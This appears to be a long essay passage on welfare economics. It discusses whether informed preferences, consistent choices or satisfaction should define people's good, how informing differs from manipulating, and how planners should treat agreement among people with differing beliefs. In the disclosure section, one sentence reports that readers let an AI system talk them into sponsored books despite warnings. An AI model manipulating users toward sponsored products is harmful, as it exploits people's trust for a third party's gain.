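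The principle gives a clear answer only if people choose consistently, and often they don't. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students choosing between the mug and a sum of money, and $7.12 among students who had just been given the mug and could sell it back. Both groups could leave with the mug or with the same amounts of money. In another study, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever time of day it would arrive, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier.

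Robert Sugden has tried to keep consumer sovereignty without assuming that people are consistent. *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) starts from the premise that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. On this view, an economy does well if people can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, at the time they want it. If a woman wants a mug on Monday and would rather have the money on Tuesday, a shop that buys and sells mugs on both days can serve her, so her change of mind is not a problem. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* compares the consumer to a real sovereign, who tells her subjects what she wants and is given it, rather than reporting her preferences to an observer who decides how much weight to give them.

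The usual objection is that people sometimes want fewer opportunities. A smoker may wish that nobody would sell her cigarettes next week. In a market she can buy a box with a time lock, but she can also buy the means of opening it early. Sugden accepts that some people want such constraints and that his criterion may need amending to deal with them, though he thinks these cases are exceptional.

False beliefs seem a more serious difficulty because they are so common. The customer who pays £3 for a branded headache tablet could have bought the same drug for £1 from the same shelf, so she had every opportunity the criterion requires. If the shop had lied to her, Sugden could object to the lie. *The market as a public space* describes it as universally accepted that traders' offers should not be deceptive. But nobody lied to Marta. She was free to spend her evenings with friends, and a criterion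 based only on what she was free to do cannot take into account that she misunderstood her options.

### Correcting the beliefs and keeping the wants

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between a person's manifest and true preferences. Her manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count when we judge what is good for people.

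An informed preference, U(f(x)), requires less than this, since it corrects only her beliefs about consequences. The case for correcting them is clearest when the mistake is fatal. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, uses the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks a cup of wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want to die, so by her own standards she made a mistake. A bystander who knocked the cup out of her hand would not be imposing his values on her.

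Hausman adds in a footnote that Gertrude might have known about the poison and drunk it to protect her son. In that case drinking it was her informed preference, and the bystander would frustrate it by stopping her. The standard is clear in both cases, but to apply it the bystander would have to know whether she knew about the poison, and he couldn't tell that from watching her lift the cup.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised deeper problems for theories that define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything. One is that information can change what a person wants as well as what she expects. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon, but reads so many detailed accounts of operations that the idea comes to disgust him. We can still work out what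 would best satisfy his old wants given the facts, but he no longer has those wants. It isn't obvious that either his old wants or his disgust should decide his career.

The other problem is that knowing what a life is like may require living it. To compare life in a monastery with life as a touring musician, an ideal adviser would need to know what living each is like. If she tried touring first, her memories of it would change what the monastery was like for her, so she wouldn't learn what it is like for a monk who had never toured. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would let her compare them reliably. Rosati argued that a person's character affects what she can appreciate, so nobody could appreciate every kind of life. If we changed Marta until she could, she might become so different that her opinions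 had little authority over the actual Marta.

Peter Railton suggested in the 1980s that we should ask what a fully informed version of a person would want her ordinary self to want. This deals with some awkward cases. For example, a fully informed Marta would not need to read the firm's redundancy policy, but she would want the real Marta to read it. Railton's proposal does not help if no single person could be fully informed.

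These objections are strongest when people are choosing between whole ways of life. Marta needs to know one fact about how her managers choose whom to dismiss, and the Dominican boys needed to know roughly what men with more schooling earned. They could learn these things without becoming different people. But some of what Marta needs to know, such as how a year of evenings with friends would feel, is closer to knowing what life in a monastery is like than to knowing a redundancy policy.

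### Counting only choices without an apparent mistake

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare from choices alone, even when people choose inconsistently. They separate the things a person can choose from the "ancillary conditions" in which she chooses, such as the time of day or the wording of the question. These conditions may affect what she chooses, but the evaluator treats them as irrelevant to her welfare. The evaluator concludes that x is better for her than y only when she unambiguously chooses x over y, which means, roughly, that she never picks y when x is available.

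Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and at $7.12 when selling.

| Alternative to the mug | What she takes when choosing | What she takes when selling | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Mug | Mug | The mug is better for her |
| $5 | Money | Mug | None |
| $8 | Money | Money | The money is better for her |

Bernheim and Rangel show that any standard that ranks more options than theirs must sometimes overrule a choice. But their standard often gives no answer. For example, it would not tell a university whether to give each student a mug or $5. Infante and colleagues report that Bernheim and Rangel tell the evaluator "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

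To reduce the ambiguity, an evaluator may discard choices he considers suspect. According to Infante and colleagues, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or act on her decision. Suppose Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. If he never noticed the fruit behind the cake, the evaluator can discard his choice of cake and conclude that fruit is better for him. If he saw both every time, neither choice is suspect and the ambiguity remains. To find out which happened, the evaluator has to watch where Joe looks or ask him what he saw, so the evaluator is no longer relying on choices alone.

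This method works best for mistakes that come and go. Marta's mistaken belief that long hours protect her job stays the same whatever the day of the week or the wording of her employer's offer, so she always takes the hours. Unless the method is refined, the evaluator must conclude that long hours are better for her. He could treat her choices as suspect because she is misinformed, but then he would have to discard all of them and have nothing left to judge by. He could learn more only by telling her the truth and seeing what she did next.

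Kőszegi and Rabin are more willing to overrule choices. For the woman who expected tails after a run of heads, they would work out what she believed from her bets, and then calculate which bet she would have preferred if she had known that past flips don't affect the next one. This method gives answers where Bernheim and Rangel's standard gives none, as long as the economist is right about what she wants from the bets.

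### The dispute over an inner rational agent

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended arranging options so that people choose better without being forced, for example by putting the fruit at the front of the cafeteria. They said the aim was to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They counted a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

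Infante and colleagues argue that this definition assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside each person whose choices are distorted by that person's psychology. They imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information anyone has ever published, but is otherwise identical to Joe. They ask whether the position of the cake in the cafeteria would still affect him.

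SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't work out from this how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his wants don't determine that, reasoning can't either, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore not change what he chooses.

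Daniel Hausman, whom they had criticised along with the economists, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). ("Econs" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational people in economics textbooks.) He questioned whether anyone needed to assume an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought we could conclude from these ordinary facts that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that he would therefore be better off taking the fruit.

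Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by describing Joe more fully. He values his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks life has a place for spontaneity. When he notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria hungry and found that he had brought only enough money for fruit, he would have regretted that. One economist suggested to them that Joe could say which situation best represents his true self. They pointed out that his answer might depend on whether he was asked in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror.

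Hausman has since accepted part of this, agreeing in his later paper that Thaler and Sunstein's position commits them to an inner agent and that people often construct their preferences as they choose. He now defends nudges on other grounds. His example is Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes two helpings of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her, so she was not mistaken in the way Gertrude was. Hausman thinks we can still call her choice a mistake because it was likely to harm her, judging by what is generally good for people. On his view, the cafeteria can put fruit at the front because fruit is healthier, health is good, and mousse has no other generally important benefit.

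That last claim is doubtful, since people eat mousse because it is delicious. Hausman's rules of thumb may well justify moving the fruit, which only makes a mousse-lover reach further. But as he acknowledges, the rules no longer measure how well people do by their own standards. A planner confident enough in them might also want to do more than move the fruit.

The two sides disagree much less about beliefs. Hausman says it makes sense to speak of cleaning up a preference that rests on a falsehood. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more for energy than another company would charge for the same supply has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less. Their criticism applies mainly to attempts to repair U. It also implies that correct beliefs are not always enough, because if a person's wants do not rank two outcomes, knowing exactly which activity leads to which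 outcome will not give her an informed preference between them.

### Going by how satisfied people are

Jeremy Bentham, who founded the utilitarian tradition in the late eighteenth century, took utility to be the pleasure or relief from pain that a person experiences. McFadden describes how later economists came to attach it to the goods she obtains instead. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. If u(t) is its reading at time t, the value of an evening is the area under the curve:

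∫ u(t) dt

A planner with such an instrument could compare Marta's evenings at work with her evenings among friends without knowing what she believed, whether her preferences were consistent, or whether she had made a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who always picks x when she could have y, but who is happier when y is all she can have. They say that if we observe this, we have learned which situation is better for her, whatever the reason she chose x.

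Researchers have to ask people how satisfied they are, and Infante and colleagues warn that the answers depend on what people are thinking about at the time. Joe might rate his life higher in the cafeteria than in front of the mirror, so satisfaction data don't fully avoid the problem created by inconsistent choices. Bernheim also thinks that measures of well-being face serious conceptual difficulties, which is one of his reasons for defining welfare by choices.

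Even a perfect hedonimeter would miss some of what people want. Suppose a woman moves home to nurse her dying father, expecting a miserable year, and has one. She was right about f and did what she thought mattered most, but judged only by how she felt, she chose badly. Many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to the machine that Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, which gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank. They want to have friends, and a convincing impression of having friends would not satisfy that want. The people in Perez-Truglia and Rubião's survey also seemed to want more from a job than satisfaction.

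We can tell such choices from mistakes by asking people what they expect. If the woman had said that nursing her father would make her happy, her misery would show that she was wrong. Satisfaction is a useful measure of one outcome that nearly everyone cares about, but if we counted only satisfaction, we would ignore other things that people may want more.

### Informing and manipulating

A good doctor and a swindler both change what people expect. Judged by its results, an influence helps a person if it moves her towards her informed preference. Results alone can't distinguish informing from manipulating, because a lie can happen to lead someone to the right choice, as the formula company's lie did for Amina. People usually also ask whether the message was true, whether the influencer was open about what he was doing, what he stood to gain, and whether the person was later glad to have been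 influenced.

*Truth.* Nadia has a painful knee, and getting rid of the pain is worth 100 to her. Counting both money and discomfort, the burden of an operation would be 20 and that of a course of exercises would be 5. She leans towards the exercises until a clinic tells her, correctly, that the operation works for 90 per cent of patients like her. The clinic also knows that the exercises work for 88 per cent, but does not tell her.

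| | Chance that the operation works | Chance that the exercises work | Value of the operation | Value of the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Nadia believes at first | 70% | 60% | 50 | 55 |
| What she believes after hearing from the clinic | 90% | 60% | 70 | 55 |
| The facts | 90% | 88% | 70 | 83 |

The clinic has told her nothing false, and her beliefs are more accurate than before. But she has switched from the better option to the worse one. A test of truth has to cover what a speaker leaves out as well as what he says. Nobody can mention everything, so an omission should fail the test only if the speaker knew the missing fact and it would have changed her choice.

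*Disclosure.* Suppose the clinic adds that it makes its money from operations. Nadia could then infer from its silence about how often the exercises work that they probably work rather well, because the clinic would have been keen to tell her if they hardly ever did. But people often fail to reason like this. Readers who received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label still let an AI system talk them into sponsored books. Disclosure doesn't give Nadia the missing figure, but it does give her a reason to get another opinion, which helps if she can find a doctor who has nothing to sell.

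*The influencer's interest.* Having something to gain from another person's choice does not make someone a manipulator, though it is a good reason to check what he says. A father who wants his daughter to give up on becoming a musician tells her that nine out of ten musicians leave the profession within five years. He made up the figure, but he has nothing to gain and believes he is protecting her. A salesman shows her accurate figures on house fires and sells her a smoke alarm, on which he earns a commission. If we judged the two men by their interests, we would excuse the father and condemn the salesman, even though it was the father who deceived her.

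*Later endorsement.* Nancy's employer enrols her in a pension plan unless she opts out. She takes this as a sign that the plan is good, stays in it, and says a year later that she is glad. Hausman, following Sugden, points out that someone like Nancy might have been just as pleased if her employer had steered her the other way, because people tend to talk themselves into liking what they have. Her colleague Omar says the same, but he would have said something different if the employer had left him out.

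| | A year after automatic enrolment | A year after being left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy | Glad to be saving | Glad to have the extra money now |
| Omar | Glad to be saving | Wishes he were saving |

Only Omar's approval is evidence that the employer did him a favour. Each employee experiences only one of the two situations, so the employer can't tell the employees apart by asking whether they are happy with the plan. It could enrol a random half of new staff and ask everyone the same question a year later. If nearly everyone in both groups was content, that would show very little about which policy was better for them. According to Hausman, Sunstein now describes people's own judgments as a good but sometimes imperfect test of whether a nudge has helped them.

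In 2010, Hausman and Brynn Welch proposed a more general distinction between rational persuasion and "shaping", which means using flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose a particular option. They object to shaping because it reduces people's control over their own choices. Infante and colleagues reply that this objection again assumes an inner agent, since real people's choices always depend on their psychology and there may be no separate self to lose control.

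When the influence works through beliefs, we can avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the person would still make the same choice if she learned everything relevant that the influencer knew, including how he had tried to influence her. Nadia would go back to the exercises, and the daughter would probably go back to her music, but she would keep the smoke alarm. This test depends only on whether the missing facts would change this one choice, so their wants don't have to be consistent about everything.

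The test can't settle every case. Nancy would be content with either policy even after she learned how the default had affected her, so the test gives no grounds for condemning her employer or for concluding that it helped her. The mother's sincere but false warning about the MMR vaccine doesn't count as manipulation under the test, even though it was harmful. If a patient's confidence makes a tablet work better, a doctor who exaggerates its effects may be giving her the relief she wants, and she would lose some of that relief if she learned what the doctor knew.

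## Counting preferences when people hold different beliefs

The people affected by a policy may expect different things from it. If they all want it anyway, economists usually say that the government should go ahead. Under the Pareto principle, when everyone prefers one option to another, whoever decides on their behalf should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that unanimous agreement does not support a policy when people agree for opposite reasons, which he called "spurious unanimity".

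Suppose a town is considering a new railway station. Aisha, who owns a shop, gains 1 if the station makes the town grow. If it doesn't, her customers take the train to better shops and she loses 1. Bram likes a quiet town, so he loses 1 if the station makes it grow. If it doesn't, he gains 1 from the convenience of having a station. Aisha puts the chance of growth at 80 per cent and Bram puts it at 20 per cent.

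| Chance of growth | Aisha's expected gain | Bram's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own estimate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 80% for both | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 50% for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% for both | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both want the station, and each expects to gain 0.6. But if p is the true chance of growth, Aisha's expected gain is 2p − 1 and Bram's is 1 − 2p. These always add up to zero, because whatever one of them gains from the station, the other loses.

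Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern one. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to make that happen. The rest love the old way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it, so they see the bridge as a convenience. Mongin thinks that an international organisation should not treat their shared support for the bridge as a reason to pay for it. The bridge may still be a good idea, but somebody has to show that in another way.

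Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that if two people satisfy Savage's axioms, differ at all in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree on infinitely many options for conflicting reasons. He also thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows the consequences. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Each group wants only one of these results, but wants it enough to accept the other. I find this less troubling, because nobody is mistaken and both groups prefer the outcome to having no bridge.

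### Why a planner cannot average tastes and beliefs separately

One solution is to average people's tastes and beliefs separately, then combine the two averages as a single person would. This works well when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) found that the result does not extend to people with different beliefs, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler explain in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014).

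The theorem, as Mongin states it, has three main conditions: everyone in the group and the planner satisfy Savage's axioms, the planner prefers whatever everyone in the group prefers, and people differ enough in both tastes and beliefs. The planner must then adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If he must also side with those who have a preference whenever the others are indifferent, no method meets all the conditions.

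The station shows how this happens. Suppose the planner gives Aisha's gains a weight of w and Bram's a weight of 1 − w, and puts the chance of growth at p. He values the station at

(2w − 1)(2p − 1)

Both residents want it, so this number has to be positive, but with equal weights it is zero. So he has to side with the same person about both tastes and facts. If he gives Aisha more weight, he must also think growth more likely than not, and if he gives Bram more weight, he must think it less likely than not.

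Suppose the planner sides with Aisha, and a second policy has the same effects as the station if the town grows, but if it doesn't, Aisha loses 3.9 and Bram gains 3.9. Aisha still expects to gain (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3.9 = 0.02), and Bram expects to gain 2.92. The planner can agree with them only if he puts the chance of growth above 79.6 per cent, just below Aisha's estimate of 80 per cent.

The planner can't give Bram's tastes much weight either. Suppose a third policy brings Aisha 0.01 whatever happens and has the same effects on Bram as the station. Both of them want it, but a planner who puts the chance of growth at 80 per cent expects Bram to lose 0.6, so he can approve the policy only if he gives Aisha more than 98 per cent of the weight.

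To avoid this result, the planner has to give up one of the conditions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that he can average tastes and beliefs separately if he respects unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Other economists would have him use people's tastes but his own probabilities, though Mongin points out that they do not say how he should choose those probabilities.

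### Two tests of an agreement

Gilboa and colleagues ask the narrower question of when an agreement between particular people is a good reason to act. They compare two trades. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on next year's oil price, because Ann thinks it will probably exceed $100 a barrel and Bill thinks it probably won't. The same equations describe both trades, but nobody can be wrong about whether she likes apples, whereas Ann's and Bill's estimates can't both be right.

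They accept some trades between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30 per cent but is willing to supply the $1 million for half of the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. If Agnes shared Barry's estimate, she would still want the deal.

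Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a requirement to the Pareto principle. Everyone affected must still prefer the change, but there must also be at least one probability that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared that belief. Agnes and Barry's deal passes, but Ann and Bill's bet and the station fail. An official can apply this test without knowing what anybody believes, as long as he knows how each outcome would affect each person. The shared probability need not be one that anyone holds, because everyone might be wrong.

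Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, begin with a bet between two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90 per cent sure the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90 per cent sure it was artificial. They bet $100, but settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, although together they would lose the $50 spent on a new pillow, whoever was right.

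In the simpler version of the test, a planner adds up everyone's expected gains using a single probability, then repeats the sum for each person's belief and every mixture of those beliefs. If a change never raises the total and sometimes lowers it, the planner can reject it without deciding whose belief is right.

| | Shared-belief requirement (Gilboa and colleagues) | Test across all reasonable beliefs (Brunnermeier and colleagues) |
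|---|---|---|
| Station that costs nothing | No ranking | Tie |
| Station that costs each resident 0.1 | No ranking | Worse than not building it |
| Agnes's company | Better than not starting it | Better than not starting it |

If the station costs Aisha and Bram 0.1 each, both still want it, because each expects to gain 0.5. Gilboa and colleagues would not count building it as an improvement, but they would not count leaving it unbuilt as one either, since both residents would object to that. Brunnermeier and colleagues would reject the station, because the total is −0.2 at every probability.

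This stronger verdict relies on stronger assumptions. To ignore people's expectations, the planner has to be sure that some people's beliefs are distorted. Adding up gains also means giving Aisha's and Bram's gains equal weight. Brunnermeier and colleagues' second version avoids this weighting by having the planner look for a better alternative under each belief. If the chance of growth is 80 per cent, for example, Bram could pay Aisha 0.6 and both would save the cost of the station.

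Their test often gives no answer when the facts affect the total. Suppose Wilson had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and suppose removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 and carry no replacement cost. The bet would be worthwhile if the chance of poison was above one in three. Stiglitz's estimate is below that and Wilson's is above it, so the planner can't tell whether the bet is worthwhile, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise him not to intervene.

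Economists are still working on both approaches. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the shared-belief requirement may be too narrow for people who do not reason with a single set of probabilities. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers which belief a planner should adopt when worried that individuals' beliefs are distorted.

Neither test detects a mistake that everyone shares. If a campaign falsely convinces the whole town that the station will cut local taxes, people will agree for the same false reason. Their agreement passes both tests because a shared belief justifies it and that belief is the only one the planner would consider. A persuader who misleads everyone is therefore harder to catch with these tests than one who misleads half the town.

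### Votes and consultations after a campaign

Suppose the town puts the station to a vote. Of its 100 voters, 55 want growth and 45 want quiet. The station would in fact bring growth, and at first everybody expects it to.

| Campaign before the vote | Yes votes from those who want growth | Yes votes from those who want quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Opponents persuade 20 of those who want growth that the station will ruin the shops | 35 | 0 | 35 |
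| Supporters persuade 30 of those who want quiet that few people will use it | 55 | 30 | 85 |

The voters want the same things in all three cases, but their votes, like Amina and Rosa's choices about infant formula, also reflect the influence of whoever shaped their beliefs. The vote count does not show how large that influence was. The mandate looks strongest after the supporters' campaign, but 30 of the 85 people who voted yes will get the growth they were trying to avoid.

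Mongin notes that votes can also differ from preferences because people vote strategically. A candidate might win every vote even though some voters preferred a rival. Mongin thinks the result would still be legitimate, since citizens have the right to decide, and he doubts that spurious agreement is a reason to question democracy. This seems right. A vote of 85 to 15 can bind the town council without proving that 85 people want a bigger town.

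A public consultation can collect more information than a ballot because people can explain their answers. If 1,000 residents send the council the same letter about traffic, that may be good evidence that 1,000 people dislike traffic, but it is much weaker evidence that the station will cause it, since they may all have copied the claim from one leaflet. The council should count the residents to learn what people care about, but it should check the leaflet's source to find out whether the station will cause traffic.

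### When people override others' choices

If voters or consumers are mistaken, someone who knows better might inform them or decide for them. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, studied when people do each. Students at German and Dutch universities could let another person choose between a guaranteed sum of money and a lottery, or impose one of the two. The lottery paid €1 more on average but had a 20 per cent chance of paying nothing. The students' own pay did not depend on what the other person got.

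In the first experiment, which analysed 300 students, the other person either saw between 0 and 1,000 sample draws from the lottery or learned the exact odds. Students intervened less often the more the person knew. In the second, with 600 students, 22 per cent intervened when the person knew nothing about the odds and about 8 per cent when the person knew them exactly. Oddly, 31 per cent intervened when the person was equally likely to know the exact odds or nothing about them. Grossmann has no firm explanation for this.

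So the other person's ignorance strongly affected whether students intervened, but the students' own tastes had more to do with which option they imposed. Among the 132 who intervened for the uninformed person, those who would have taken the certain sum themselves were 26 percentage points more likely to impose it. Grossmann had also asked students how many people would take the certain sum if they knew the odds. Students whose estimate was one standard deviation higher were only 11 points more likely to impose that option. These estimates were biased, because students tended to think that other people shared their preferences.

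Grossmann then told students which option the other person would choose with full information. This information influenced those who intervened, but he could not show that it mattered more than their own preference. When the student and the other person both preferred the certain sum, 43 of 54 interveners imposed it. When both preferred the lottery, only 12 of 23 imposed the lottery. The other 11 imposed the certain sum, which neither they nor the other person preferred. They may have wanted to avoid feeling responsible for a loss.

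About 80 per cent of students shared the missing odds when they had the chance, whether or not they could also impose an option. Among those who could do both, 6 per cent of the 236 who shared the odds imposed an option, compared with 24 per cent of the 54 who withheld them. Students were about 13 percentage points less likely to share the odds if they expected that people who didn't know them would be more likely to choose the option the students themselves liked. Grossmann calls keeping people uninformed for this reason "paternalism by omission", and suggests that it explains why health officials do not correct smokers who overestimate the risks.

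These last comparisons were exploratory and involved few people. The experiments also made correction unusually easy, since the students knew the true odds and could state them in one number. An official who forecasts the effects of a railway station can much more easily let his own preferences influence what he tells people.

### Who may correct beliefs

The case for expert correction rests on the difference between tastes and beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that a person may well ask an expert about probabilities but cannot sensibly ask one what her tastes should be. An engineer can tell Bram how many trains will stop at the station without telling him how much to value quiet. Even if experts stay silent, voters will still hear from campaigners.

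In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is not certain, Mill thought the bystander should only warn him and let him decide. Under this rule, almost anyone may offer a correction, but overriding a choice requires an urgent threat, a well-established fact and little doubt about what the person wants.

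Political decisions seldom meet those conditions. Gilboa and colleagues point out that there is no accepted way to determine the probability of many events, such as a war breaking out in the Middle East next year, so an expert who corrects a voter may just be replacing one opinion with another. Grossmann's results suggest that people who decide for others will often impose their own tastes, perhaps without noticing. A government that could discount votes based on false beliefs would also be tempted to find such beliefs mainly among its opponents.

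An expert who dismisses people's beliefs may also lose information. Mongin gives an example with an urn, to which I have added numbers. The urn holds 100 balls, 5 of them white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even, counting zero as even. Both say it is probably odd.

Each person must have drawn a white ball, since someone who drew a black one would think the total was probably zero. Each answer is reasonable, because there is a 95 per cent chance that the other ball was black. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that there were two white balls, so the total is even. He should treat their unanimous belief as evidence, but he would be wrong to adopt it. If the two heard each other's answers, they would both change their minds without his help.

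This is a good argument for discussion before a vote, at least when people know different things and can trust what they hear. The argument is weaker when they share a misleading explanation, because talking can reinforce the mistake, as it might among Marta's colleagues.

Competing sources can help when one source has a reason to leave something out. The clinic that sold Nadia an operation didn't tell her how well exercises worked, but a physiotherapist would gladly have done so. If the station's supporters sent Aisha a leaflet promising growth and Bram one promising quiet, an opponent could print the two side by side. Competition protects voters only if they see both sources and somebody gains from revealing the missing fact.

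The council could also publish the competing forecasts, with the reasons for each, instead of trying to settle the disagreement. It could ask residents whether they would still want the station if the other side's forecast was right. Agnes would say yes about her company, but Aisha and Bram would both say no about the station. Bram might then ask for a ban on new building nearby, which would protect him if his forecast was wrong. Aisha would probably stop supporting the station if it came with that ban, and the council would have to choose openly between her interests and his.
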